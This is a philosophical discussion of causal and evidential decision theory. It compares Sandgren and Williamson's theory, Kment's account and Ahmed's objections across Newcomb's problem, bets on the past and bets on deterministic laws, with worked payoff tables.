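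Since no weight moves between the two predictions, the million has a total weight of 0.5 for both acts. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, and the $1,000 difference doesn't depend on the agent's credence in predetermination. So she can follow the exclusion rule in the six-state table and still always take both boxes.

The individual weights are peculiar, though. The agent has credence 0.0045 that both the past determines that she takes one box and the predictor wrongly forecast two. When she evaluates one-boxing, this combination gets a weight of 0.22725, about fifty times her credence in it. A causal theorist can reply that the weight is meant to preserve her credence about what is in the box, because taking one box would not change the contents, and not to express how likely she would be to find herself in that state.

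The method needs an addition to handle Suzie's bet on the past. To evaluate Bet 1, she has to remove the weight from the pair in which P is true. In Newcomb's problem she could keep that weight with the same prediction, but Bet 1 has no live outcome in which P is true. All the weight therefore goes to the outcome in which P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Likewise, all the weight for Bet 2 goes to its live outcome, so Bet 2 is worth $1. We can add a rule that the agent keeps the weight with the same payoffs where a live pair allows it and otherwise rescales. The method then recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and Bet 2 in Suzie's.

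With this clause, the method gives the same values that SDT gives once we merge all states with the same payoffs. An act loses its weight in a merged state only if it is impossible throughout that state, which is exactly when the agent rescales under the clause. Choosing between the two ways of redistributing weight in Newcomb's problem therefore also means choosing how finely to divide the states.

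Moving the weight of a ruled-out state to a live state with the same payoffs can lead to bad advice when the agent slightly doubts determinism. Suppose Suzie has credence 0.5 in P, 0.499 that the past and the laws determine that she takes Bet 1, and 0.001 that they leave her choice open, in which case P is false. Bet 1 is still certain to lose $1. Bet 2 wins $1 unless her choice is open, when it loses $10. To evaluate Bet 2, she must rule out being determined to take Bet 1, and that state's 0.499 moves to the only live state with the same payoffs, the one in which her choice is open. The −$10 outcome then has a weight of 0.5, so Bet 2 is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −$4.50. The method recommends Bet 1, which she knows will lose, although she would almost certainly win Bet 2. Rescaling over the three separate states values Bet 2 at about $0.98.

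### Solomon's reply and the choice of states

Solomon grants that SDT achieves two of its aims, avoiding Ahmed's counterexamples and letting people deliberate about choices they believe may be predetermined. He doubts that it achieves a third, which is to recommend two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. He thinks this is what philosophers developed CDT to do. If SDT applied to the six states, it would recommend one-boxing to nearly anyone who takes predetermination seriously, and his doubts would clearly be justified.

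Sandgren and Williamson can answer that the states of Newcomb's problem need not mention predetermination. Their definition of a dependency hypothesis leaves only the two coarse states of the usual table. With only these states, an agent who trusts a 99% accurate predictor doesn't know which act-state pairs would break the laws, so she rules out none of them and takes both boxes.

Solomon's original argument assumes that CDT gives the same result however finely we divide the states. If so, a coarser table only hides the undefined utilities inside larger cells. Sandgren and Williamson can reject this assumption for SDT, because they hold that how an agent divides the states affects which outcomes she should take seriously.

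Sandgren and Williamson have already given a similar answer to Ahmed, who argued in a 2015 paper that every Newcomb problem amounts to a lottery between a predictor who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong. If the columns are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing then has a much higher expected payoff. Sandgren and Williamson reply that these columns are not dependency hypotheses. The contents of the box are already fixed, so a correct prediction of one-boxing would have been incorrect if the agent had taken both boxes.

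That reply is stronger than the one Sandgren and Williamson need for the six states. Whether the prediction is right depends partly on the agent's act, so causal theorists have always had reason to reject columns defined by whether it is right. But the agent does not influence any of the six states, and if we allow small violations of the laws, each state settles what either act would yield. The only objection to these states is that they contain more detail than the payoffs require, yet SDT needed that extra detail to get Kment's bet on the past and a coin right. Sandgren and Williamson would therefore need a reason, independent of the verdicts they want, to divide the states finely in that case and coarsely in Newcomb's problem.

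Even with coarse states, SDT doesn't always recommend two-boxing. Kment describes a version in which the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. She then knows that taking both boxes with the million inside, or one box with nothing inside, would break the laws. Applying SDT to the two coarse states, she excludes both outcomes, values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, and takes one box. Sandgren and Williamson could accept that SDT doesn't recommend two-boxing universally, since a predictor whom the laws make infallible is not the one in the usual problem. Kment notes that some philosophers have been drawn to one-boxing when the predictor is certain to be right, even if they would otherwise take both boxes.

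### Kment's account

Kment accepts that an agent who takes predetermination seriously may have to take one box. He reaches this conclusion from a different starting point, by asking what she should hold fixed while she deliberates.

He first rejects the rule that she should choose the act most likely to cause good results. In one of his examples, you can press a button before 8 p.m., which will cause the world to improve. If you don't, Mary will certainly press hers soon afterwards, with the same effect. Of your two options, only pressing would cause the improvement, but you have no reason to press, because the world will improve anyway. Stating the rule in terms of counterfactuals instead of causes gives the right answer here, but brings back the problem of Suzie's bets.

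On Kment's view, causation matters because it determines which facts the agent should take as given. A fact is unaffected if it is distinct from her options and her decision is not one of its causes. Unless causes can work backwards in time, the unaffected facts include the laws of nature and everything in the past. If she is certain that something is an unaffected fact, she should remain certain of it when she supposes that she performs an act. Kment calls this principle Fixity, and he regards considering possibilities in which such a fact is false as a form of wishful thinking.

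Next, Kment imagines an adviser who shares the agent's values, is perfectly rational, and knows every unaffected fact. If an act is compatible with those facts, the adviser can work out what it would lead to. Kment calls the value of that outcome the act's real value. The agent doesn't know what the adviser knows, so she should use her best estimate of the real value.

If determinism is true and the agent is going to decline a bet, accepting it is incompatible with the unaffected facts, so the adviser has no value to assign to accepting. A standard causal theorist then considers the nearest world in which the agent accepts, where the laws differ slightly. Kment thinks this violates Fixity, because the agent is certain that the actual laws hold. On Kment's view, she should instead estimate the act's value on the assumption that it has one.

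Let ♦A be the proposition that act A is compatible with all the unaffected facts, and let b range over complete descriptions of those facts. Then

U(A) = Σ Cr(b|♦A) · u(A,b),

where the sum includes only the descriptions compatible with A. Kment leaves open whether a person is free to perform an act that the past excludes. His reason for assuming ♦A is only that otherwise the act has no real value to estimate.

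In Suzie's case, Bet 1 is compatible with the unaffected facts exactly when P is false. If she assumes that it is compatible, she is certain that P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Bet 2 is compatible exactly when P is true, so it is likewise worth $1, and she should take it.

In the six-state table, one-boxing is compatible with the four states that do not determine two-boxing. Conditioning on these states gives the same result as dropping the inconsistent pairs and rescaling. Kment also proves that his values are a mixture of evidential and causal ones. The agent uses EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine her choice and CDT on the assumption that they do not. She then weights the two results by how likely each assumption is, given ♦A. For one-boxing, the weights here are 0.45/0.55 = 9/11 and 0.1/0.55 = 2/11:

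One-boxing: 9/11 × 990,000 + 2/11 × 500,000 ≈ $900,900

Two-boxing: 9/11 × 11,000 + 2/11 × 501,000 ≈ $100,100.

An agent who is certain that her choice is determined should therefore take one box, whether or not she thinks the predictor is infallible. If she is certain that it is not determined, she should take both. Kment has to restrict causal dominance accordingly. He allows an agent to prefer an act because it does better in every state only if her credence in each state stays the same whichever act she assumes is compatible with the unaffected facts. In the six-state case, her credence that the million is there is about 0.90 if she assumes that one-boxing is compatible with those facts and about 0.10 if she assumes that two-boxing is, so the restricted principle does not apply.

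An advantage of Kment's account over SDT is that nobody has to decide how finely to divide the states. The account describes the unaffected facts in as much detail as possible, and merging descriptions that have the same payoffs does not change what it means for an act to be compatible with the facts. It therefore avoids the mistake about the coin, but it recommends one-boxing in many cases where a causal theorist would take both boxes.

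His account can also give surprising advice about simple bets. In one example, an agent must assert either L, a principle that would be a deterministic law if true, or its negation. She wins 1 if her assertion is true and nothing if it is false. She has credence 0.6 that L is true and the past determines that she denies it, 0.1 that L is true and the past determines that she asserts it, and 0.3 that L is false and her choice is open. To evaluate asserting L, she drops the first possibility, which leaves L with a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, she drops the second, which leaves its negation with a probability of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

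So she should deny L, even though she is 70% confident that it is true. In Kment's version, her credence that she will assert L if L is false is 1/7, so her act is no evidence about L. If her credences match the frequencies, people in her position who assert L are right 70% of the time, and those who deny it are right 30% of the time. Kment finds the verdict plausible on reflection, because a causal theorist should ignore what her act indicates about the possibilities that remain. But denying L is a losing policy, which is hard to defend when the bet is just on whether L is true. Ahmed, who introduced bets of this kind, thinks the agent should assert what she believes.

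### Certain losses that Kment's account allows

Kment's formula excludes outcomes that conflict with the unaffected facts, but it does not exclude every outcome the agent has ruled out. Suppose an agent is certain that her choice is open and that an oracle has correctly predicted it. She may accept a bet that pays $100 if the oracle predicted that she would decline and loses $10 if it predicted that she would accept. She has credence 0.5 in each prediction.

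The past and the laws leave accepting compatible with either prediction, so his formula excludes neither outcome. It values accepting at 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so she should accept, even though she is certain that she will lose $10. His account protects an agent from sure losses, such as Suzie's, that depend on facts she does not influence, but not from those that depend on foreknowledge of an open choice. As with Santa's gifts, an agent who wants to avoid such losses needs some other reason to exclude the win.

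### The sudden change at certainty

Kment considers an objection to his treatment of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is right and has credence 0.5 that the million is in the box. She is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a chance of 0.99, without determining that she performs it. Both acts are then compatible with the unaffected facts, and one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. These values stay the same if the chance rises to 0.999 or 0.9999. But if she becomes certain that the past and the laws determine her act, the value of one-boxing jumps to $990,000 and that of two-boxing falls to $11,000, so she should take one box. Seidenfeld objected to this kind of jump.

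Kment replies that the jump follows from two reasonable premises: the values depend heavily on how likely the million is to be in the box, and the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with the unaffected facts. While each act has some chance, this assumption gives her no new information, and her credence in the million stays at 0.5. Once she is certain that her act is determined, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with those facts amounts to assuming that she takes one box, which raises her credence to 0.99. The same assumption about two-boxing lowers it to 0.01. Since these credences change abruptly, we should expect the values to change abruptly too.

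The jump occurs only when a chance reaches certainty. There is no jump in the table of credences in predetermination as the agent grows more confident that something determines her choice. But the reply does not remove the original difficulty. According to the reply, the jump comes from the assumption that each act is compatible with the unaffected facts, so a critic who finds the jump implausible can treat it as evidence against that assumption.

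Kment defends the assumption partly on the ground that it gives good advice about bets on the past, but a small change to Suzie's case weakens this defense. Suppose P now says that the past and the laws give a chance of 0.9999 that Suzie takes Bet 2, and that if P is false, they give the same chance that she takes Bet 1. Either bet is then compatible with the unaffected facts whether P is true or false, so his formula, like CDT, values Bet 1 at $9 more than Bet 2. Yet Suzie is almost certain that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2. Anyone who thought she should obviously take Bet 2 in the original case will probably think so here too.

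## Whether leaving out ruled-out outcomes amounts to evidential decision theory

Under SDT and under Kment's account, an agent sometimes takes one box where CDT requires her to take both. Someone who drops ruled-out outcomes can therefore seem to be following EDT without acknowledging it. Whether she is depends on three questions. Does the exclusion rule force her to use EDT's weights for the remaining outcomes? Can she justify dropping an outcome without appealing to what her act is evidence for? If she can, do further principles that are hard to reject still lead from the rule to EDT?

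### The weights the rule leaves open

EDT gives ruled-out outcomes zero weight, as the exclusion rule requires, but so do other rules.

To prove this, suppose that an act A has live outcomes in at least two states, K and K′. EDT's weights for them, Cr(K|A) and Cr(K′|A), are both positive. Move a small amount of weight from K to K′. The weights still sum to 1 and every ruled-out outcome still has zero weight, so the new weights satisfy the exclusion rule. But they are not EDT's weights, so the rule does not entail EDT. If the two outcomes differ in utility, the new weights also give A a different value.

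The proof needs an act with two live outcomes. When every act has only one, as in Suzie's bets, every rule that drops ruled-out outcomes gives the same values as EDT. This is why bets on the past can make the exclusion rule look identical to EDT.

With more live outcomes, the ranking of two acts can also depend on how a rule distributes the weight. If A's best live outcome is better than B's worst, and B's best is better than A's worst, some permitted weights favour A and others favour B. The rule settles the ranking by itself only if the ranges do not overlap in this way.

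Shifting weight arbitrarily is enough for the proof, but it is hardly a serious theory of choice. SDT is a serious theory, and we can say exactly when it agrees with EDT. By the definition of conditional credence,

Cr(K|A) = Cr(K) · Cr(A|K) / Cr(A).

So EDT multiplies the agent's credence in each state by how likely she is to perform A in that state, and then rescales. SDT keeps her credences in the live states in their original ratios. The two theories therefore give A the same weights if Cr(A|K) is the same in every state in which A is live. This condition means that, once she has set aside the states that exclude A, performing A gives her no further evidence about which state she is in.

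This condition holds whenever each state determines what the agent does, because Cr(A|K) is then 1 in every state where A is live. Sandgren and Williamson have an example with two acts:

| | P (determines A2) | Q (determines A1) | R (determines A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 (ruled out) | −100 | 200 |
| A2 | 100 | 0 (ruled out) | 0 (ruled out) |

They contrast Barbara, who is practically certain of Q and should take A2, with Ian, who is practically certain of R and should take A1. Let x be an agent's credence in R divided by the sum of her credences in Q and R. SDT values A1 at 300x − 100 and A2 at 100, so she should take A1 if x is above 2/3. EDT gives the same values, because the agent takes A1 exactly when Q or R is true. Kment's account also agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that her choice is determined.

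The theories differ when some states leave an agent's choice open. The following example is not from the literature. An agent has credence 0.45 in each of N1 and N2, which leave her choice open, and 0.1 in D, which determines that she takes A2.

| | N1 (0.45) | N2 (0.45) | D (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 200 (ruled out) |
| A2 | 101 | 1 | 50 |

N1 and N2 resemble the full and empty boxes in Newcomb's problem. A2 yields 1 more than A1 in each of them, but A1 is good evidence for N1. The agent has credence 0.45 that she will take A1, and credence 0.9 in N1 given that she does. Her credence is therefore 0.405 that she takes A1 in N1 and 0.045 that she takes A1 in N2. She divides the remaining 0.55 among A2 in N1 (0.045), A2 in N2 (0.405) and A2 in D (0.1).

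| Theory | Weights for A1 in N1, N2, D | Weights for A2 in N1, N2, D | Value of A1 | Value of A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 65 | 50.9 |
| EDT | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.08, 0.74, 0.18 | 90 | 18.1 |
| SDT | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 50 | 50.9 |

CDT and EDT both recommend A1, and SDT recommends A2. CDT favours A1 because of the 200 it would yield in D, which contributes 20 of the 65 even though the agent is certain she will not get it. EDT leaves out the 200 but favours A1 because taking it would be evidence for N1 over N2, which would be good news. SDT leaves out the 200 and does not treat A1 as evidence for N1 over N2, so neither reason for A1 applies. An agent who follows the exclusion rule can therefore reject EDT's advice even when CDT gives the same advice.

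### The laws of nature and the news

Ahmed objects that a causal theorist is not entitled to drop ruled-out outcomes, and his objection applies whatever weights she uses for the others. According to Sandgren and Williamson, he argues that CDT requires an agent to consider what would happen if she acted otherwise than she will, and to count the worlds in which she does so "even if those worlds are certainly non-actual". In the abstract of *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed says that CDT gives bad advice because it takes into account only an act's effects and not its causes.

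Sandgren and Williamson answer that counterfactual reasoning belongs in the calculation of expected utility, but that an agent may first use her beliefs about the actual world to decide which outcomes to include. They agree that dropping an outcome because it has zero credence conditional on the act would be "ad hoc evidentialism". They instead exclude outcomes based on the agent's unconditional belief about what the laws allow.

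This ground is causal in one respect, because the agent does not influence the past or the laws. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* explains why a causal theorist needs a move like this. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together entail what the agent will do, so she cannot hold both fixed while she varies her act. Lewis's account of counterfactuals holds the past fixed but lets the laws vary. Sandgren and Williamson hold both fixed, so when a state excludes an act, the agent has no outcome of that act in that state to consider.

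Their distinction matters because belief about the laws and conditional credence can exclude different outcomes. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly, but thinks the laws would have allowed a mistake. She has zero credence that she will take both boxes and find the million, but she doesn't think that outcome would break a law. As Sandgren and Williamson point out, SDT excludes outcomes based on what she thinks the laws allow, not her confidence in the predictor. If she has no other ground for excluding outcomes, SDT recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one.

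So SDT differs from EDT, but here it does so by keeping outcomes that the agent has ruled out, which exposes her to sure losses like the one with Santa's gifts. If she drops those outcomes too, her only reason for doing so is that her act would be conclusive evidence against them, and Sandgren and Williamson's defence does not cover that reason.

Their reply faces a harder test when the laws clearly do exclude an outcome, as in a variant of the earlier case of the smoker who fears a gene for cancer. Smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer −10. She is certain that the gene, if she has it, will give her cancer and also determines that she smokes. Without the gene, she will not get cancer and her choice is open. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.5.

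| | Gene (0.5) | No gene (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −9 | 1 |
| Abstain | −10 (ruled out) | 0 |

CDT values smoking at −4 and abstaining at −5, so it recommends smoking. SDT also values smoking at −4, but abstaining with the gene would break the laws, so it values abstaining at 0 and recommends abstaining, as EDT does. Yet abstaining doesn't prevent cancer, and in the only state where she could do either, smoking is better by 1.

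SDT excludes the −10 because of the laws, as Sandgren and Williamson require. But abstaining gains value because the agent now evaluates it assuming that she lacks the gene. Abstaining would be evidence that she lacks it, but would not help make this true. So an exclusion made for a causal reason can still lead to the news management that causal theorists object to.

Dropping the −10 without moving its weight elsewhere doesn't help. Abstaining would then have a total weight of only 0.5, and the ranking would depend on where we set the zero of the utility scale. On the present scale, smoking is worth −4 and abstaining 0. If we add 10 to every utility in the table, which should make no difference, smoking is worth 6 and abstaining only 5.

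Other ways of rescaling besides SDT's can cause the same problem. Abstaining has one live outcome, so every version of the exclusion rule values it at 0. If w is the weight on the gene when the agent evaluates smoking, smoking is worth 1 − 10w. She should therefore abstain unless w is below 0.1, although her credence that she has the gene is 0.5. Similarly, in the example with N1, N2 and D, SDT would recommend A1 if A2 paid less than 41 in D, although A2 is better by 1 in both states that leave the choice open.

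Sandgren and Williamson could accept that the smoker should abstain. Suzie's Bet 2 gains value in a similar way, since SDT evaluates it on the assumption that P is true, and taking the bet would be evidence for P without making it true. Nearly everyone approves of the result in her case. The cases differ in that no state leaves Suzie's choice open, whereas the smoker's choice is open if she lacks the gene, but the exclusion rule does not depend on this difference. Someone who wants fixed weights and immunity to sure loss must exclude the −10, and so will usually have to abstain.

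### Predictors who are certain to be right

According to Kment, Nozick and Levi both noted the appeal of the view that one should take both boxes if the predictor might be wrong but only one if he is infallible. An agent who follows the exclusion rule, and so drops every ruled-out outcome, has an obvious reason to agree. If the predictor is infallible, she drops the outcomes in which he is wrong, and taking one box is better in those that remain. If he might err, those outcomes stay in, and she can use causal weights and take both boxes.

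But "infallible" is ambiguous. An agent may be certain that the predictor is right, or certain that the past and the laws guarantee it. The table below gives each theory's recommendation when the agent is not certain in advance of what she will do. In the first two columns, she is also certain that nothing has settled her choice. SDT uses the two states of the usual table.

| | Right 99% of the time | Certainly right, though the laws allow errors | Certainly right because the past and the laws guarantee it |
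|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| SDT, excluding only what would break the laws | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Kment's account | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| Dropping every ruled-out outcome and rescaling | both boxes | one box | one box |
| EDT | one box | one box | one box |

J. Howard Sobel thought that an agent who faces an infallible predictor could not consistently treat herself as free. To do so, she would have to regard a false prediction as possible, which the case rules out by stipulation. Sandgren and Williamson reply that if determinism is true, an agent in a sense faces an infallible predictor whenever she chooses. Sobel's contradiction would then arise in every decision, so anyone who thinks that freedom is compatible with determinism has reason to reject his argument.

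Some defenders of one-boxing treat a wrong prediction as impossible when it is only very unlikely. The post *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem* compares two payoff tables for a predictor who has been right 100 times out of 100. The two-boxer's table has four outcomes. The one-boxer's table marks the two that require a wrong prediction as "not possible", and the post calls it an epistemic failure to consider them. But a perfect record does not make an error impossible. If the agent's credence in an error is above zero, she cannot omit those outcomes under the exclusion rule, and she needs a further argument for giving them little weight.

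A commenter on the post raises a different difficulty, which he credits to Drescher. A rational person has never walked into traffic that she could see, so she might conclude that she cannot. It would then be impossible for traffic to hit her as she crossed, and she might decide that crossing is safe. The mistake is to exclude an outcome only because she is sure she will not perform the act that leads to it. The definition of a ruled-out outcome prevents this by requiring positive credence in the act. If she has some credence that she will cross, being hit is not ruled out and counts against crossing.

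Oesterheld (2017), in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, looks for a firmer basis for the debate over Newcomb's problem, where each side finds its own answer obvious. We can state the principle in his title precisely as the claim that changing the utility of a ruled-out outcome should never change which act the agent ought to choose. For a theory with fixed weights, this principle is equivalent to the exclusion rule, because a large enough change in utility can offset any positive weight, as the bookie's prizes did.

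Put this way, the principle conflicts with causal dominance when the predictor is certainly right. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better in both columns. Now change only the payoffs of the two outcomes that the agent has ruled out:

| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 (ruled out; formerly $0) |
| Take both boxes | $0 (ruled out; formerly $1,001,000) | $1,000 |

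One-boxing is now better in both columns. Causal dominance therefore recommends taking both boxes in the original table and one box in this one, while Oesterheld's irrelevance principle requires the same choice in each table. No theory can satisfy both principles in this case. Oesterheld's principle is therefore not neutral between the two sides, because a causal theorist who accepts it has to restrict dominance.

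The principle also depends on when the agent rules an outcome out. If the opaque box were transparent and she could see that it was empty, she would have ruled out every outcome in which it held the million. Both CDT and EDT would then recommend taking the $1,000. In the discussion of *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem*, one commenter argues that she should still leave it, because agents disposed to leave it never face an empty box. The commenter is evaluating a disposition from before she looked, and the irrelevance principle does not support that argument once she knows what the box contains.

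Nothing so far counts against two-boxing when the predictor is fallible. One could try to extend the result by rejecting, as Seidenfeld did, any sudden change in advice when the predictor becomes certain to be right. But this requirement falls well short of EDT. Suppose an agent uses causal weights up to 90% accuracy and then shifts them smoothly until they match EDT's at 100%. Her advice doesn't change suddenly at certainty, and she drops the ruled-out outcomes when the predictor is infallible. Yet she takes both boxes at 80% accuracy, where EDT recommends taking one. EDT's defenders need a stronger argument to justify its weights at every level of accuracy. Abram Demski has attempted one based on bets offered at different times, and Ahmed has attempted another.

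### Ahmed's lottery between predictors

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Ahmed argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one. He thinks people are tempted to do so by a well-documented cognitive illusion. That might explain why many people treat the two differently, but it would not show that they are wrong. The argument against treating them differently is the one mentioned earlier, which treats a fallible predictor as a lottery between one who is certainly right and one who is certainly wrong.

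If the predictor is certainly right, dropping the ruled-out outcomes leaves $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. If he is certainly wrong, it leaves nothing for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. For a 99% accurate predictor, weighting these payoffs by 0.99 and 0.01 gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. EDT gives the same values, at this and every other level of accuracy. If the argument works, someone who accepts the exclusion rule for infallible predictors must also follow EDT in the ordinary problem.

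The argument's weak point is that it uses a weight of 0.99 for both acts. Sandgren and Williamson reply that "the prediction is right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because the agent's act influences whether the prediction is right. SDT therefore does not allow her to use it in her calculation.

The restriction matters far beyond this argument, because SDT's method becomes EDT if we allow any states whatever. Split each state K into "K, and the agent performs A" and "K, and she does not". When she evaluates A, she has ruled out A together with every state of the second sort, so she drops them all. Her credences in the remaining states are Cr(K and A), which add up to Cr(A). Rescaling gives

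Cr(K and A) / Cr(A) = Cr(K|A),

which is EDT's weight. In the example with N1, N2 and D, this would change SDT's values from 50 and 50.9 to EDT's 90 and 18.1. Ahmed's lottery has the same effect, since the contents of the box and the correctness of the prediction together reveal what the agent does.

A causal theorist has good reason to reject such states, because the agent influences whether they obtain. This reason does not apply if something she cannot influence carries the same information. Suppose the organisers drew lots yesterday to choose between two prediction machines. The past and the laws guarantee that the good machine is right and the bad machine is wrong. The agent has credence 0.99 that the organisers used the good machine, and credence 0.5 that she will take one box whichever machine they used.

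| Machine | Opaque box | Credence | What the past and the laws determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | one-boxing |
| Good | empty | 0.495 | two-boxing |
| Bad | $1,000,000 | 0.005 | two-boxing |
| Bad | empty | 0.005 | one-boxing |

Her act influences neither the machine nor the contents. Yet if she drops the act-state pairs that would break the laws and rescales her credences, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. In this case, Ahmed's lottery is a real one that took place yesterday, and the reply that her act influences the states no longer works.

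Sandgren and Williamson can still reply that these four states are too fine-grained, as they could with the six. With the usual two states, both acts are lawfully possible in each state. SDT then assigns $500,000 to taking one box and $501,000 to taking both, so the agent should take both.

That reply makes SDT's advice depend on trivial details. Suppose the organisers add a bonus of $1 if they used the good machine, whatever the agent now does. The four states then have different payoffs, so they count as four dependency hypotheses. SDT drops the unlawful pairs and values one box at $990,000.99 and both boxes at $11,000.99. SDT favoured two-boxing by $1,000 before the bonus was added, and now favours one-boxing by $979,000, even though the agent can't affect whether the bonus is paid.

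Sandgren and Williamson might try to keep the dollar from changing SDT's recommendation by merging any states in which one act is better than the other by the same amount. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in all four states, so those states would merge, and SDT would again recommend taking both boxes. But in Ahmed's original bets on the past, Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 by $9 whether or not P is true, so P and its negation would merge too. SDT would then have no outcomes to exclude, and Suzie would again take the bet she knows she will lose.

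Defining states by their payoffs also conflicts with the irrelevance principle, because a tiny change to an outcome that the agent has ruled out can reverse SDT's recommendation. In the earlier case of an agent who is unsure of determinism, consider the version where A2 pays 2 in R. State P, which determines that she takes A2, then has the same payoffs as R, which leaves her choice open. The two states merge, and SDT values A1 at 5.59 and A2 at 2. If A1's payoff in P is 9.99 instead of 10, P and R are separate states and SDT excludes A1 in P, even though the agent is certain that she will not get this payoff. A1's value falls to 1.18, and SDT recommends A2.

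These problems disappear if the agent describes everything outside her influence as finely as she can, as Kment does. She must then accept one-boxing with the two machines, as in the earlier case with six states. How often she agrees with EDT depends on how confident she is that the past and the laws have settled her choices.

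## Responses that do not leave outcomes out

SDT and Kment's account give no weight to outcomes that conflict with the past and the laws, which keeps Suzie from taking a bet she is certain to lose. Other philosophers try to defend CDT without leaving out any outcomes. Some argue that Suzie has no decision to make, so CDT gives her no bad advice. Others argue that CDT goes wrong only because it relies on the wrong counterfactuals.

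### Denying that the agent has a decision

J. Howard Sobel's argument about infallible predictors carries over to Suzie. Bet 1 can't be open to her if P is true, nor can Bet 2 if P is false, so she has nothing to decide. Sandgren and Williamson reply that this argument would threaten every choice in a deterministic world, even the choice of whether to take an umbrella.

James Joyce's version does not threaten ordinary choices. According to McNamara, Joyce doesn't think that certainty about determinism prevents an agent from seeing herself as free. He objects to the way the states in the table already settle the act in decisions like Suzie's. An agent can take or leave her umbrella whether or not it rains, but P and its negation each allow Suzie only one bet. Elga (2021) reports in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that Joyce concludes such states are not independent of her acts in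 the way a causal dominance argument requires.

On either version, the causal theorist cannot give advice in some cases where good advice is easy to find. One is Sandgren and Williamson's second bet on the past, which Barbara and Ian face. A2 is certain to pay 100, which it does in state P, while A1 loses 100 in Q and wins 200 in R. The ruled-out outcomes are all worth 0. Barbara, who is almost certain of Q, should take A2, and Ian, who is almost certain of R, should take A1. But if neither has a decision to make, we cannot say that they should act differently.

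Ordinary CDT gives both Barbara and Ian the right advice. If each has credence 0.98 in the state they favour and 0.01 in each of the others, it values A1 at −96 for Barbara and 195 for Ian, and A2 at 1 for each. A causal theorist who denies that they have a decision therefore gives up good advice to avoid bad advice in other cases. But CDT does give bad advice in a similar case, where a third agent has credences of 0.9 in P, 0.01 in Q and 0.09 in R. If she takes A1, she is nine times as likely to win 200 as to lose 100, so A1 is worth 170 to her. CDT values it at only 17 and recommends A2, which it values at 90.

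Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, attributes to Joyce the further claim that a decision theorist can ignore the columns in which a deterministic theory is true, even if the agent is confident of the theory, because one of her apparent options is impossible if it is true. When the bet is on the theory itself, betting against it wins in every remaining column, so the agent should bet against it however good her evidence for it is. Kment's bet on determinism led to the same difficulty.

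### Why the past or the laws would have been different

If two worlds have the same deterministic laws and match exactly at one time, they match at all times. So if Suzie takes Bet 2, any world in which she takes Bet 1 must differ from ours in its laws or at every moment of its history. Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by looking at the worlds most similar to ours in which its antecedent is true, and they disagree about which of these two differences matters less to similarity.

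Lewis's preference for keeping the past and letting the laws fail has strange consequences. McNamara illustrates this with an example from Cian Dorr, in which Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career would have rested on a mistake.

Dorr argues in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) that if an event had gone differently, the laws would have been the same and history would have been different all the way back. The difference would usually have been very slight until shortly before the event, so we can still rely on most of what we know about the past when we consider what would have happened.

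### The bet on the laws

Ahmed devised a bet that exploits Lewis's choice. In Elga's restatement, D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. The agent endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Her evidence favours D, and she is certain that her choice influences neither D nor the distant past. It seems obvious that she should endorse D.

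With Lewis's counterfactuals, CDT recommends the opposite. Suppose, for example, that the agent has credence 0.8 that D is true and she will endorse it, 0.1 that D is true and she will deny it, and 0.1 that D is false.

| What is the case | Credence | If she endorsed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and she denies it | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
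| D is false | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, D and the past determine that she endorses D. If she had denied it, the laws would have been different, so D would have been false and her denial correct. In the middle row, D would likewise have been false if she had endorsed it, so she would have been wrong. CDT therefore assigns endorsing a value of 0.8 and denying a value of 0.9, although she is 90% confident that D is true. The difference equals her credence that D is false. The table omits the odd possibility that D is false but would have been true if she had acted otherwise. In that case the two acts do equally well, so denying is still never worse.

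Most of the value of denying D comes from an outcome the agent has ruled out. The top row contributes 0.8 of the 0.9, but she is certain that the top row does not describe her situation if she denies D. The bet on the laws and the bet on the past therefore have a similar problem, even though she is not certain to lose by denying D.

### Law-abiding causal decision theory

Williamson and Sandgren want CDT to use the obvious columns, "D is true" and "D is false". Endorsing is then worth 0.9 and denying 0.1. To use these columns, they need counterfactuals on which the laws don't change with the agent's choice, and they describe two ways to get them.

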